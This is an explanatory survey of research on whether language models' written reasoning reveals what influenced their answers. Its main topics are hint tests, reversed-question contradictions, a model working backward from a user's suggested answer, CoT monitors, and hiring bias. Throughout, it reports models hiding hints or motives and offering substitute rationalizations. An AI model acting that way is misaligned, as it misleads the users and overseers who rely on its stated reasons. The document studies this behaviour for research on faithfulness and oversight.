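When researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, language models often switch to the hinted answer and write an argument for it that never mentions the hint. In tests of reasoning models, the models failed to acknowledge the hint in about a tenth to three-quarters of switched answers, depending on the model, the hint and the method of counting. Some newer models disclose hints more often than older ones, but disclosure has not improved steadily.

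Unmentioned influences are easier to study with planted hints than with hiring decisions. It may be reasonable either to hire or to reject an applicant with mixed credentials, but a multiple-choice question has a correct answer. If a hint points to a wrong answer and the model argues for it, the argument is faulty even if it sounds convincing.

### How a hint test works

Researchers ask a model a question without a hint, then ask it again with one, such as a statement that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint. The disclosure rate is the share of these switches where the hint is acknowledged.

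Suppose a model answers 100 questions both ways, and B is always wrong.

| Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint | Questions | Reasoning mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | 10 | 0 |
| Not B | B | 30 | 15 |
| Not B | Not B | 60 | 20 |

Only the second row contains answers that the hint could have changed to B. In the first row, the model would have chosen B anyway, so leaving out the hint doesn't conceal a reason for its answer. In the third, it rejected the hint, perhaps remarking that the professor must be mistaken. The disclosure rate would be 35 percent across all 100 questions and 37.5 percent across all answers of B. Among the switches alone, it is 15 out of 30, or 50 percent.

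Some of the 30 switches may still be due to chance. If 3 answers change to B when the model is asked again without a hint, the hint probably caused only about 27 of the switches. If all 15 mentions are among those 27, the rate is 15 out of 27, or 56 percent.

### From patterns of "A" to leaked answer keys

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits this kind of test to Turpin and colleagues, who introduced it in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one of their experiments, the model first saw several solved examples whose answer was always "A." It then tended to choose "A" for a new question and argued for that option without mentioning the pattern. In another, the question came with a suggested answer.

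Turpin and colleagues also asked models questions involving social stereotypes, and the models used the same ambiguous evidence to support different conclusions. As an invented example, a model might read that one man outside a bank was checking his phone and another was looking around, and have to say which of them was planning a robbery. A model that suspects whichever man belongs to a stereotyped group can call looking around suspicious, then call checking a phone suspicious when the men's groups are swapped.

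Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave reasoning models six kinds of hints with questions from two standard tests, MMLU (many academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). According to Young, when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 39 percent. The reasoning that omitted hints tended to be longer, so the models weren't leaving them out to save space.

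Chen and colleagues also found that training models to get correct answers at first made them modestly more likely to disclose that they had used a hint, but further training didn't help. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. This version used 498 questions and more explicit hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models disclosed the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. The table shows the rates for five of the hints.

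| What the hint claims | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorization | 79.4% |

The sixth hint, which always put the target answer first, changed too few answers for a fair comparison. Models disclosed the stolen answer key more than twice as often as an earlier answer attributed to them, so the influences they omitted were not mainly the most improper ones.

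These figures depend heavily on the method used to judge the reasoning. In Young's main analysis, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the answer depended on the hint. A second method, which first searched for telltale phrases, put disclosure of the professor's opinion at 97.3 percent, compared with 53.9 percent in the main analysis. If a model notes that a professor favors B and then gives a separate argument for B, the phrase search counts that as disclosure, but a judge looking for dependence may not.

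### Contradictory answers without a hint

Few people plant misleading hints in their own questions, so these tests could exaggerate the problem. But Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found similar behavior without planting hints. They gave 15 leading models 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions. Each pair compared the same two things in opposite order, so the correct answer was yes to one question and no to the other.

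Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, correctly answered that the Ajay River in India is not south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere. But when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, the model also answered no 63 percent of the time. In one of these responses, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, even though it had compared the same two places by hemisphere to answer the first question.

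GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in this way on 13.5 percent of the pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37 percent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning on 0.04 percent (two pairs). Weaker biases could be more common, because the researchers counted a pair only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the model also leaned toward yes or toward no on similar questions.

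A change in wording may lead a model to recall different facts, so its reasoning could be mistaken but faithful. In about half of the contradictory pairs, a typical model gave inconsistent facts, such as two release dates for the same film, but didn't switch arguments. In another 18 percent, the model used the same facts but argued differently, which faulty recall can't explain. The researchers also found signs of the lean toward yes or no in models' internal activations before the models began reasoning, which suggests that the lean shaped the arguments.

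### Working backward from a suggested answer

Interpretability researchers, who study models' internal calculations, have traced this process in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and claimed to have worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate that cosine directly.

The model's chain of thought gave the cosine as 0.8. Internally, it had reached that figure by dividing the suggested answer by the 5 it was about to multiply by:

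4 / 5 = 0.8

Multiplying 0.8 by 5 then gave the user's answer. The model wrote its steps as if it had worked forward from the cosine, but it had started with the user's answer.

The researchers tested this account by suppressing the internal features that represented the suggested answer and the division, which made the model less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the model changed its reasoning to reach the new one. On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model calculated the root and answered correctly whatever the user suggested.

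This is the most direct evidence that a model can construct reasons to fit an answer, but it comes from one model and a few selected problems. It also doesn't show why the model relied on the hint. The hint's influence may be harder to locate in longer arguments. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a hint may introduce a slight bias that builds up as the model reasons, so no single sentence would have to be false.

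### Is it misleading to leave out a hint?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that omitting a hint may make an explanation incomplete without making it unfaithful. A model's internal calculation involves far more than a few paragraphs can describe, so every written explanation leaves something out. What the model does write may still reflect how it reached the answer.

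They reasoned that if omissions are a matter of selection, a model that leaves out the hint once should mention it on another try. They generated 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of several responses would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, this chance reached about 90 percent with 16 responses when the hint was a professor's opinion. Extra responses made little difference when the hint was in metadata or a visual marker.

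But users normally read one response. If each response had a 13 percent chance of disclosing the hint, at least one of 16 responses would disclose it 89 percent of the time. The model Zaman and Srivastava used to detect disclosures was also unreliable. Only 36 percent of those it reported were real, and it missed 69 percent of the real ones. More responses create more chances for false alarms, which may explain part of the apparent rise.

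Their other main test examined whether reasoning that omits the hint still affects the answer. Let p(question, reasoning) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after reading a particular question and chain of thought. They calculated two effects:

direct effect = p(with hint, original reasoning) − p(without hint, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(without hint, new reasoning) − p(without hint, original reasoning)

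The new reasoning is what the model wrote after seeing the hint. Suppose the model normally gives the hinted answer 10 percent of the time. If adding the hint while keeping the original reasoning raises this to 35 percent, the direct effect is 25 points. If removing the hint but keeping the new reasoning gives 30 percent, the indirect effect is 20 points.

When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on every task, so the arguments helped produce the answers. But an argument can influence an answer without revealing what prompted the argument. If a model rejects an applicant for lack of experience, the employer would want to know whether the applicant's name led the model to generate an argument for rejection.

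Models can also give reasons unrelated to the influence, rather than just leaving it unmentioned. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed text in a model's own chain of thought instead of in the question. One of the 50 tasks was to list the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, and the inserted text contained a resolution to avoid Einstein. The motive it gave was either extreme, such as hatred of humans, or plausible, such as pseudoscientists' misuse of Einstein's name. The researchers then asked the model why Einstein wasn't on the list.

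Qwen3-235B disclosed the plausible motive 70.9 percent of the time but the extreme one only 17.9 percent. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the plausible motive 35.3 percent of the time and the extreme one 5.1 percent. When models didn't disclose the motive, they often gave other explanations, such as wanting scientists from a range of fields.

Some of these rates are probably too low. The paper reports as many follow-up answers as responses with inserted text, so the rates seem to include cases in which the model ignored the text and had no omission to explain. DeepSeek-R1 ignored the plausible motive about 44 percent of the time. If none of those cases counted as disclosure, the model disclosed the motive in about 63 percent of the cases where it acted on that motive. The same correction barely changes the result for extreme motives.

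### Hints that take work to use

A model may fail to mention a hint because it can use the hint without writing anything down. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) by creating 131 hints of varying difficulty. One was a software update note that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

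They also replaced multiple-choice questions with math problems whose answers are hard to guess. On a multiple-choice test, a model may get a question wrong once, then solve it unaided the next time, when a hint is present. If the model doesn't mention the hint, a researcher would wrongly conclude that it hid using it. This can happen only when the hint is correct, but it isn't rare. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.1 a second try, without hints, at questions it had gotten wrong, it answered about 31 percent correctly.

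Some of METR's clues were too complex for a model to use without written reasoning. In 21,272 responses based on such clues, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is lenient, since a model that claimed to have seen a calculation in a dream would pass if it wrote out the calculation. When METR required models to acknowledge the clue, they did not do so reliably, even on complex clues.

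METR also had another model read the problem and the reasoning, but not the clue, and decide whether the first model had used one. It caught 99.3 percent of the responses that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of the others. An answer to a hard math problem is suspicious when the reasoning doesn't contain a real solution. A woman's name could influence a hiring recommendation without leaving such a gap, because the recommendation doesn't need a proof and a model can recognize the name without writing anything down.

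Newer models show a similar difference between simple and complex hints. Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5. Simple hints gave the answer directly, while models had to decode the complex ones. For example, a complex hint might number the letters from A = 0 and give the answer as the remainder when X + D is divided by 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26 and the remainder is 2, which corresponds to C.

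When given a simple hint pointing to a wrong answer, models chose that answer without disclosing the hint more often than they chose it with no hint. The difference was 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the difference was never more than 5 points, and models that followed a hint generally wrote out how they decoded it. Dhoot notes that models may have ignored these hints because they couldn't decode them or were less inclined to follow them.

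Harder hints may offer less protection as models improve. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could already multiply large numbers without writing out the steps, though most of the other models couldn't. Still, Dhoot found that models often disclosed hints they could have decoded silently. On every task in this second experiment, each model mentioned more than 70 percent of the hints it followed.

### Has disclosure improved?

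Comparing rates from different studies can give a false impression of progress. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 39 percent of the hints it followed in Chen and colleagues' test and 74.8 percent in Young's, but Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have received updates, and the judges may have applied different standards. Even on the same DeepSeek-R1 responses, Claude 3 Opus finds much less disclosure than Claude Opus 4.8.

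Comparisons within Young's study are fairer. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025, disclosed hints 89.9 percent of the time, compared with 74.8 percent for the older DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3.5-27B disclosed them 68.3 percent of the time, compared with 56.3 percent for the older QwQ-32B.

A user who reads only the final answer may see the opposite trend. A keyword search found that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale mentioned the hint in 5.3 percent of its final answers, compared with 72.5 percent for DeepSeek-R1. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), found that the 12 models together mentioned the hint only in the chain of thought in 55.4 percent of cases, and in neither the chain of thought nor the final answer in 11.8 percent.

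These omissions may be less evasive than they look. The prompt told models to select one answer and didn't ask for an explanation, so there was little reason for a short reply to mention the hint. The keywords also included common words such as "source" and "evaluation," which can appear in a long chain of thought for reasons unrelated to the hint.

Results for commercial models don't show steady progress either. In 2025, Anthropic reported that its newer models used hints too rarely for these tests to be informative. But when researchers repeated Chen and colleagues' test on thirty models in 2026, every model, including Claude Fable 5, still followed some wrong hints. GPT-5 disclosed such hints fairly often, while the later GPT-5.6 models rarely did. For many of these models, researchers could read only summaries of the chain of thought. None of these tests covers the GPT-6 models.

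All thirty models were also more likely to disclose wrong hints than correct ones. The typical gap was 34 percentage points, and it was still 19 points after the researchers removed questions that a model could sometimes answer correctly without help. Tests like Young's, which use only wrong hints, may therefore overstate how often models disclose what influences them.

Even a high disclosure rate for one hint is weak evidence that a model discloses other influences. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) notes that researchers have to design a separate test for each task or shortcut. It proposes measuring how strongly the answer depends on the chain of thought and how strongly it depends directly on the prompt. Like Karvonen and Marks's correction for race and gender, these measurements require access to a model's internal calculations.

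## How far does the comparison between people and language models hold?

The comparison holds best for behavior. Some studies of people and some of language models found that they weighed the same facts differently depending on an applicant's gender, race or religion, and left that feature out of their stated reasons. The comparison is weaker for causes, because psychologists have linked criterion shifting to motives such as protecting one's self-image, and nobody has established that models have such motives. Few model studies measure hiring criteria at all. But researchers can test some explanations more directly in models than in people, because they can rerun a model on altered applications and change its internal calculations.

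### Matching the designs

| | Studies of people | Studies of language models |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about criteria | Ratings of each credential's importance | Reasoning written before the answer |
| Comparison | Different participants read different versions | One model reads both versions |
| Confidence | Ratings of one's own objectivity | Rarely measured, but readers see a fluent justification |

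Importance ratings put a number on every credential, including those the applicant lacks, while a chain of thought covers only what the model happened to write about. When Gemini 2.5 Flash treated Christopher Taylor's exam score as a serious obstacle, it didn't state how much exams count in general, so we can't tell from the text whether that weight changed. Written reasoning is closer to the reasons people gave in the foreman experiment, which they may simply have come up with after choosing.

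How often a model mentions an influence also depends on the material it is judging. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, had six models choose the better of two texts and justify the choice. They labeled one text as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, then swapped the labels. The swap changed how often Qwen3-235B chose a given text by 32 percentage points for factual answers and 29 points for creative writing. Yet its justifications mentioned the dates 57 percent of the time for factual answers and only 5 percent of the time for creative writing. Each figure comes from only 100 pairs of texts. If this pattern holds more widely, we should expect models to mention such influences rarely in hiring, where judging an applicant is often a matter of taste.

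The model studies have the advantage in the second row of the table because they can compare decisions on the same application. But a thousand runs of one model are more like one evaluator answering a thousand times than like a thousand human participants, so the results may be precise without applying to any other model. The effects on a labor market also differ, because human employers with opposite biases can partly offset one another, while employers who all use the same model would share its bias.

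The comparison is weakest for confidence. Evaluators' sense of objectivity is a belief about themselves, while a model's fluency is a quality of its text that mainly affects the reader. Asking a model whether gender influenced it is closer to measuring a sense of objectivity. *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (2026) had models choose between actions that reflected competing values, one proposed by a man and the other by a woman. Swapping the genders changed some choices, but the models' reports of whether gender had influenced them matched these changes poorly. Gender seemed to matter most when a model had only a weak preference between the two values, much as prejudice mattered most for applicants with mixed records.

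Smith and Miller's objection to the crisis center experiment also applies here. A model that reads one version of a scenario can't observe what it would have chosen in the other, so an inaccurate report isn't necessarily a sign of overconfidence. Uhlmann and Cohen also made the stronger claim that feeling objective makes people discriminate more. The model experiment didn't test for a similar effect.

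### Do models weight credentials differently by group?

*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring a model's hiring criteria. The researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash score fictional freelance software developers in France, whose experience, skills, daily rate, reputation and name varied independently. They combined 10,800 profiles with 16 project descriptions. For each of the 172,800 combinations, the model estimated the chance of hiring on a ten-point scale, where 2.5 meant 25 percent. The researchers then used regression to find how much weight the model gave each attribute, as in policy capturing.

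Too little experience lowered an applicant's score by 2.25 points, and having no reputation on the freelance platform lowered it by 1.2. Female and Arabic names changed the average score by no more than 0.002 points, but the penalties for particular shortcomings depended on the name. The table, calculated from the regression, compares men with Arabic names to otherwise identical men with European names.

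| Applicant | Difference for an Arabic name |
|---|---|
| Meets every requirement | −0.026 points |
| Has too little experience | +0.045 points |
| Has no reputation on the platform | −0.094 points |

The model penalized men with Arabic names less for lacking experience and more for lacking a reputation. It also penalized women less for inexperience, but more for not having worked in the client's industry. An audit of average scores would have missed these differences.

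Even the largest difference in the table lowers the estimated chance of hiring by less than one percentage point, so it would matter only for applicants who were nearly tied. The researchers also calculated their margins of error from just 16 groups of scores, one for each project description, which can make small effects look more certain than they are.

Weighting criteria differently for different groups isn't necessarily criterion shifting. An evaluator who shifts criteria to help a favorite plays down whatever the favorite lacks. Gemini gave experience less weight when men with Arabic names lacked it, but gave reputation more weight when they lacked that, so it wasn't consistently helping or hurting them. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that the model uses demographic information to infer competence, which would be closer to statistical discrimination. Demographic characteristics mattered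 more when they had the model rank applicants side by side instead of scoring them separately. They designed the test so that they could also run it on human recruiters, but they haven't done so yet.

Researchers could also ask a model for its criteria, but its answers might be inaccurate. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers had models choose on behalf of various characters, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer. They used these choices to estimate how heavily each model weighted each attribute, then asked the model to report its weights. For GPT-4o, the correlation between the reported and estimated weights was 0.46, so the reports accounted for about a fifth of the variation. Training the model to report its weights accurately raised the correlation to 0.71. A model's importance ratings could therefore contain information about its criteria, but researchers would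 have to check them against its decisions, as they do with people.

### Is there a counterpart to self-image?

Neither the police chief replication nor the Berlin experiment established that people shift their criteria to protect their self-image. These studies therefore don't justify the claim that people shift criteria to feel fair while models do so for some other reason.

Models can behave as if they had a stake in their earlier answers. *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models judged neutral features more favorably when they belonged to the option the model had chosen. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model was less likely to change its answer when it could see its first one. When researchers told the model that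 the first answer came from another model, seeing it made no significant difference (the model changed its answer 33.2 percent of the time with the first answer visible and 31.3 percent with it hidden).

A person who shifts hiring criteria to justify a biased choice might be protecting their pride, but a model could do the same without any self-image. Models learn from human writing, in which people usually stick to what they have just said, so text that supports the earlier choice may simply be the most likely continuation. A model may also treat its own answer as more reliable than another model's.

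Training may be a more plausible counterpart to the wish to look fair. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) contrasts reasoning models with ordinary models that reason only when prompted. Training shapes the ordinary models' reasoning to look helpful and harmless, like the rest of their output. This could teach a model to leave race out of its reasons, even if it has no goal of looking fair when it makes a decision. Developers train reasoning models mainly on whether the final answer is right, which should put less pressure on how their reasoning looks. If that pressure explained the omissions, reasoning models should disclose more, but QwQ-32B disclosed no more than the ordinary model in the loan test.

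### Does the written reasoning affect the decision?

Arcuschin and colleagues cite a distinction that Emmons and others drew in 2025 between reasoning as computation and reasoning as rationalization. In computation, a model needs the written steps to reach its answer, as when it decodes a complex hint. In rationalization, the text justifies an answer that the model could have reached without it. A model's reasoning about a hiring decision can easily be rationalization, since the model can answer yes or no without writing anything first.

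Reasoning can still affect a decision that doesn't require it. The racial gap that Karvonen and Marks found disappeared when models reasoned first, which should not have happened if reasoning only justified decisions that were already fixed. The gap returned when models were told to be selective, but this result is less clear for Claude, because Claude Sonnet 4 rejected nearly everyone and the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead. Arcuschin and colleagues found smaller effects, but this is weaker evidence that reasoning reduces bias, since their prompts and some of their models also differed.

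In a larger comparison, Tan and colleagues found no reliable benefit from asking models to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict. They tested 18 models with and without a request for a two- or three-sentence explanation. With explanations, the average gap between the best and worst treated groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points when models compared résumés directly, and from 6.3 to 7.2 points when they scored résumés for a shortlist. Some models improved and others got worse, with no significant trend. Reasoning may help a particular model with a particular prompt, but an employer can't assume that it will.

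Even if reasoning changes the answer, the stated reason may not be what changed it. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested this by adding the information that a model had listed as missing. Small open-weight models answered trivia questions by choosing among options with short profiles, then named an option they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. One model's stated reason for ruling out a film was that the profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence about the director's death, the model switched to that film. It didn't switch when the added sentence was irrelevant but of similar length.

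Rastogi ran 387 such tests on three models. When only one of the two sentences made a model switch to the option it had rejected, the missing fact did so about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence. But the difference was not significant when Rastogi tried three other models, or when the original three had six options instead of four. Irrelevant sentences also changed more choices when Rastogi added them to the rejected option than to one the model hadn't mentioned, so a switch alone doesn't prove that the reason mattered. About a third of the specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact.

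The same test would work for hiring if researchers also varied the applicant's gender. Suppose a model rejects a woman for lack of management experience, then accepts her once her résumé includes it. Then the stated reason affected the decision. But if the model accepts a man without that experience, it applied the requirement only to her, much as the Manhattan restaurant required experience only from the Black tester.

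Reasons that a model gives after deciding are weaker evidence. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers left a model's choice to chance and then asked the model to explain it. The explanations fit whichever choice came up. When they gave the model both a choice and a reason in advance, it reported that reason. An explanation can therefore fit a choice well without having caused it.

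### Looking inside

Researchers can also intervene in a model's calculations, as Karvonen and Marks did when they removed information about race and gender. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) found a direction in a model's activations along which scoring biases were concentrated and used it to steer the model's scores.

Measuring how much expertise a model attributes to each candidate could help separate misperception from a change in criteria. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) measured this using a direction that tracks expertise. Neither these measurements nor hiring rates differed significantly by race or gender, so the study found no hiring bias to explain. But if a model hired more men while attributing equal expertise to men and women, misperceived expertise would be an unlikely cause. The model might instead be weighting expertise differently or favoring men when making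 the final decision.

Internal analysis doesn't always reveal a cause. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied factual questions that came with a hint from an authority in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. An automated monitor could detect which answers had changed, but seven internal analyses couldn't isolate a compact mechanism behind the changes.

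### A police chief experiment for models

Researchers don't seem to have tested whether a model changes its importance ratings for hiring criteria to suit male or female applicants. They also don't seem to have randomly varied whether it sets its criteria before or after reading an application. Ul Haq and colleagues found no significant demographic gaps when they used a fixed scoring formula, but they didn't compare it with letting the models choose their own weights, so we can't tell whether the formula prevented any bias.

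A model version of the police chief experiment would use the streetwise and educated profiles, each with a man's name and a woman's name. In each run, the model would read one of the four applications, rate the importance of each credential and decide whether to recommend an interview. Criterion shifting would look the same as it does in people. Researchers would need new jobs and profiles, because models have probably encountered the original study in their training data. A model that recognized the study could respond to the experiment instead of the applicant, like the participants who had done a similar study before.

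The experiment would cost far less to run on a model than on people. If a model's ratings varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and ratings varied between people with a standard deviation of 2 points, researchers would need about 3,100 model runs or 50,000 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 0.1-point shift. This assumes the shift is the same for every job. The table shows what the results could mean.

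| Do the ratings shift with gender? | Do the decisions? | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Criterion shifting is possible |
| Yes | No | The model's account changes, but its choices don't |
| No | Yes | The bias enters elsewhere, or the ratings misreport the weights |
| No | No | Any bias is too small to detect |

The first result would show only that criterion shifting is possible, because gender might affect the ratings and decisions separately. To test whether changing the criteria causes the bias, researchers could randomly assign the model to one of four conditions:

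- It rates the criteria after reading the application.
- It rates them before reading and has to keep those ratings.
- It rates them before reading but may revise them afterward.
- It receives fixed ratings from another run of the same model.

Letting the model revise its ratings of the hiring criteria would show whether commitment matters or thinking about the job first is enough, as in the control proposed for the human commitment experiment. Giving the model ratings from another run would show whether it has to set the criteria itself. If those ratings worked equally well, an employer could write one set of criteria and give it to the model with every application.

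If the bias remained in all four conditions, it could be affecting how the model assesses credentials or how it makes the final decision. The model might also not be applying its own ratings. For example, it could state that experience counts for 60 percent of the decision, then give it 60 percent for men and 45 percent for women. Researchers would have to estimate the weights from many of its decisions to detect this.
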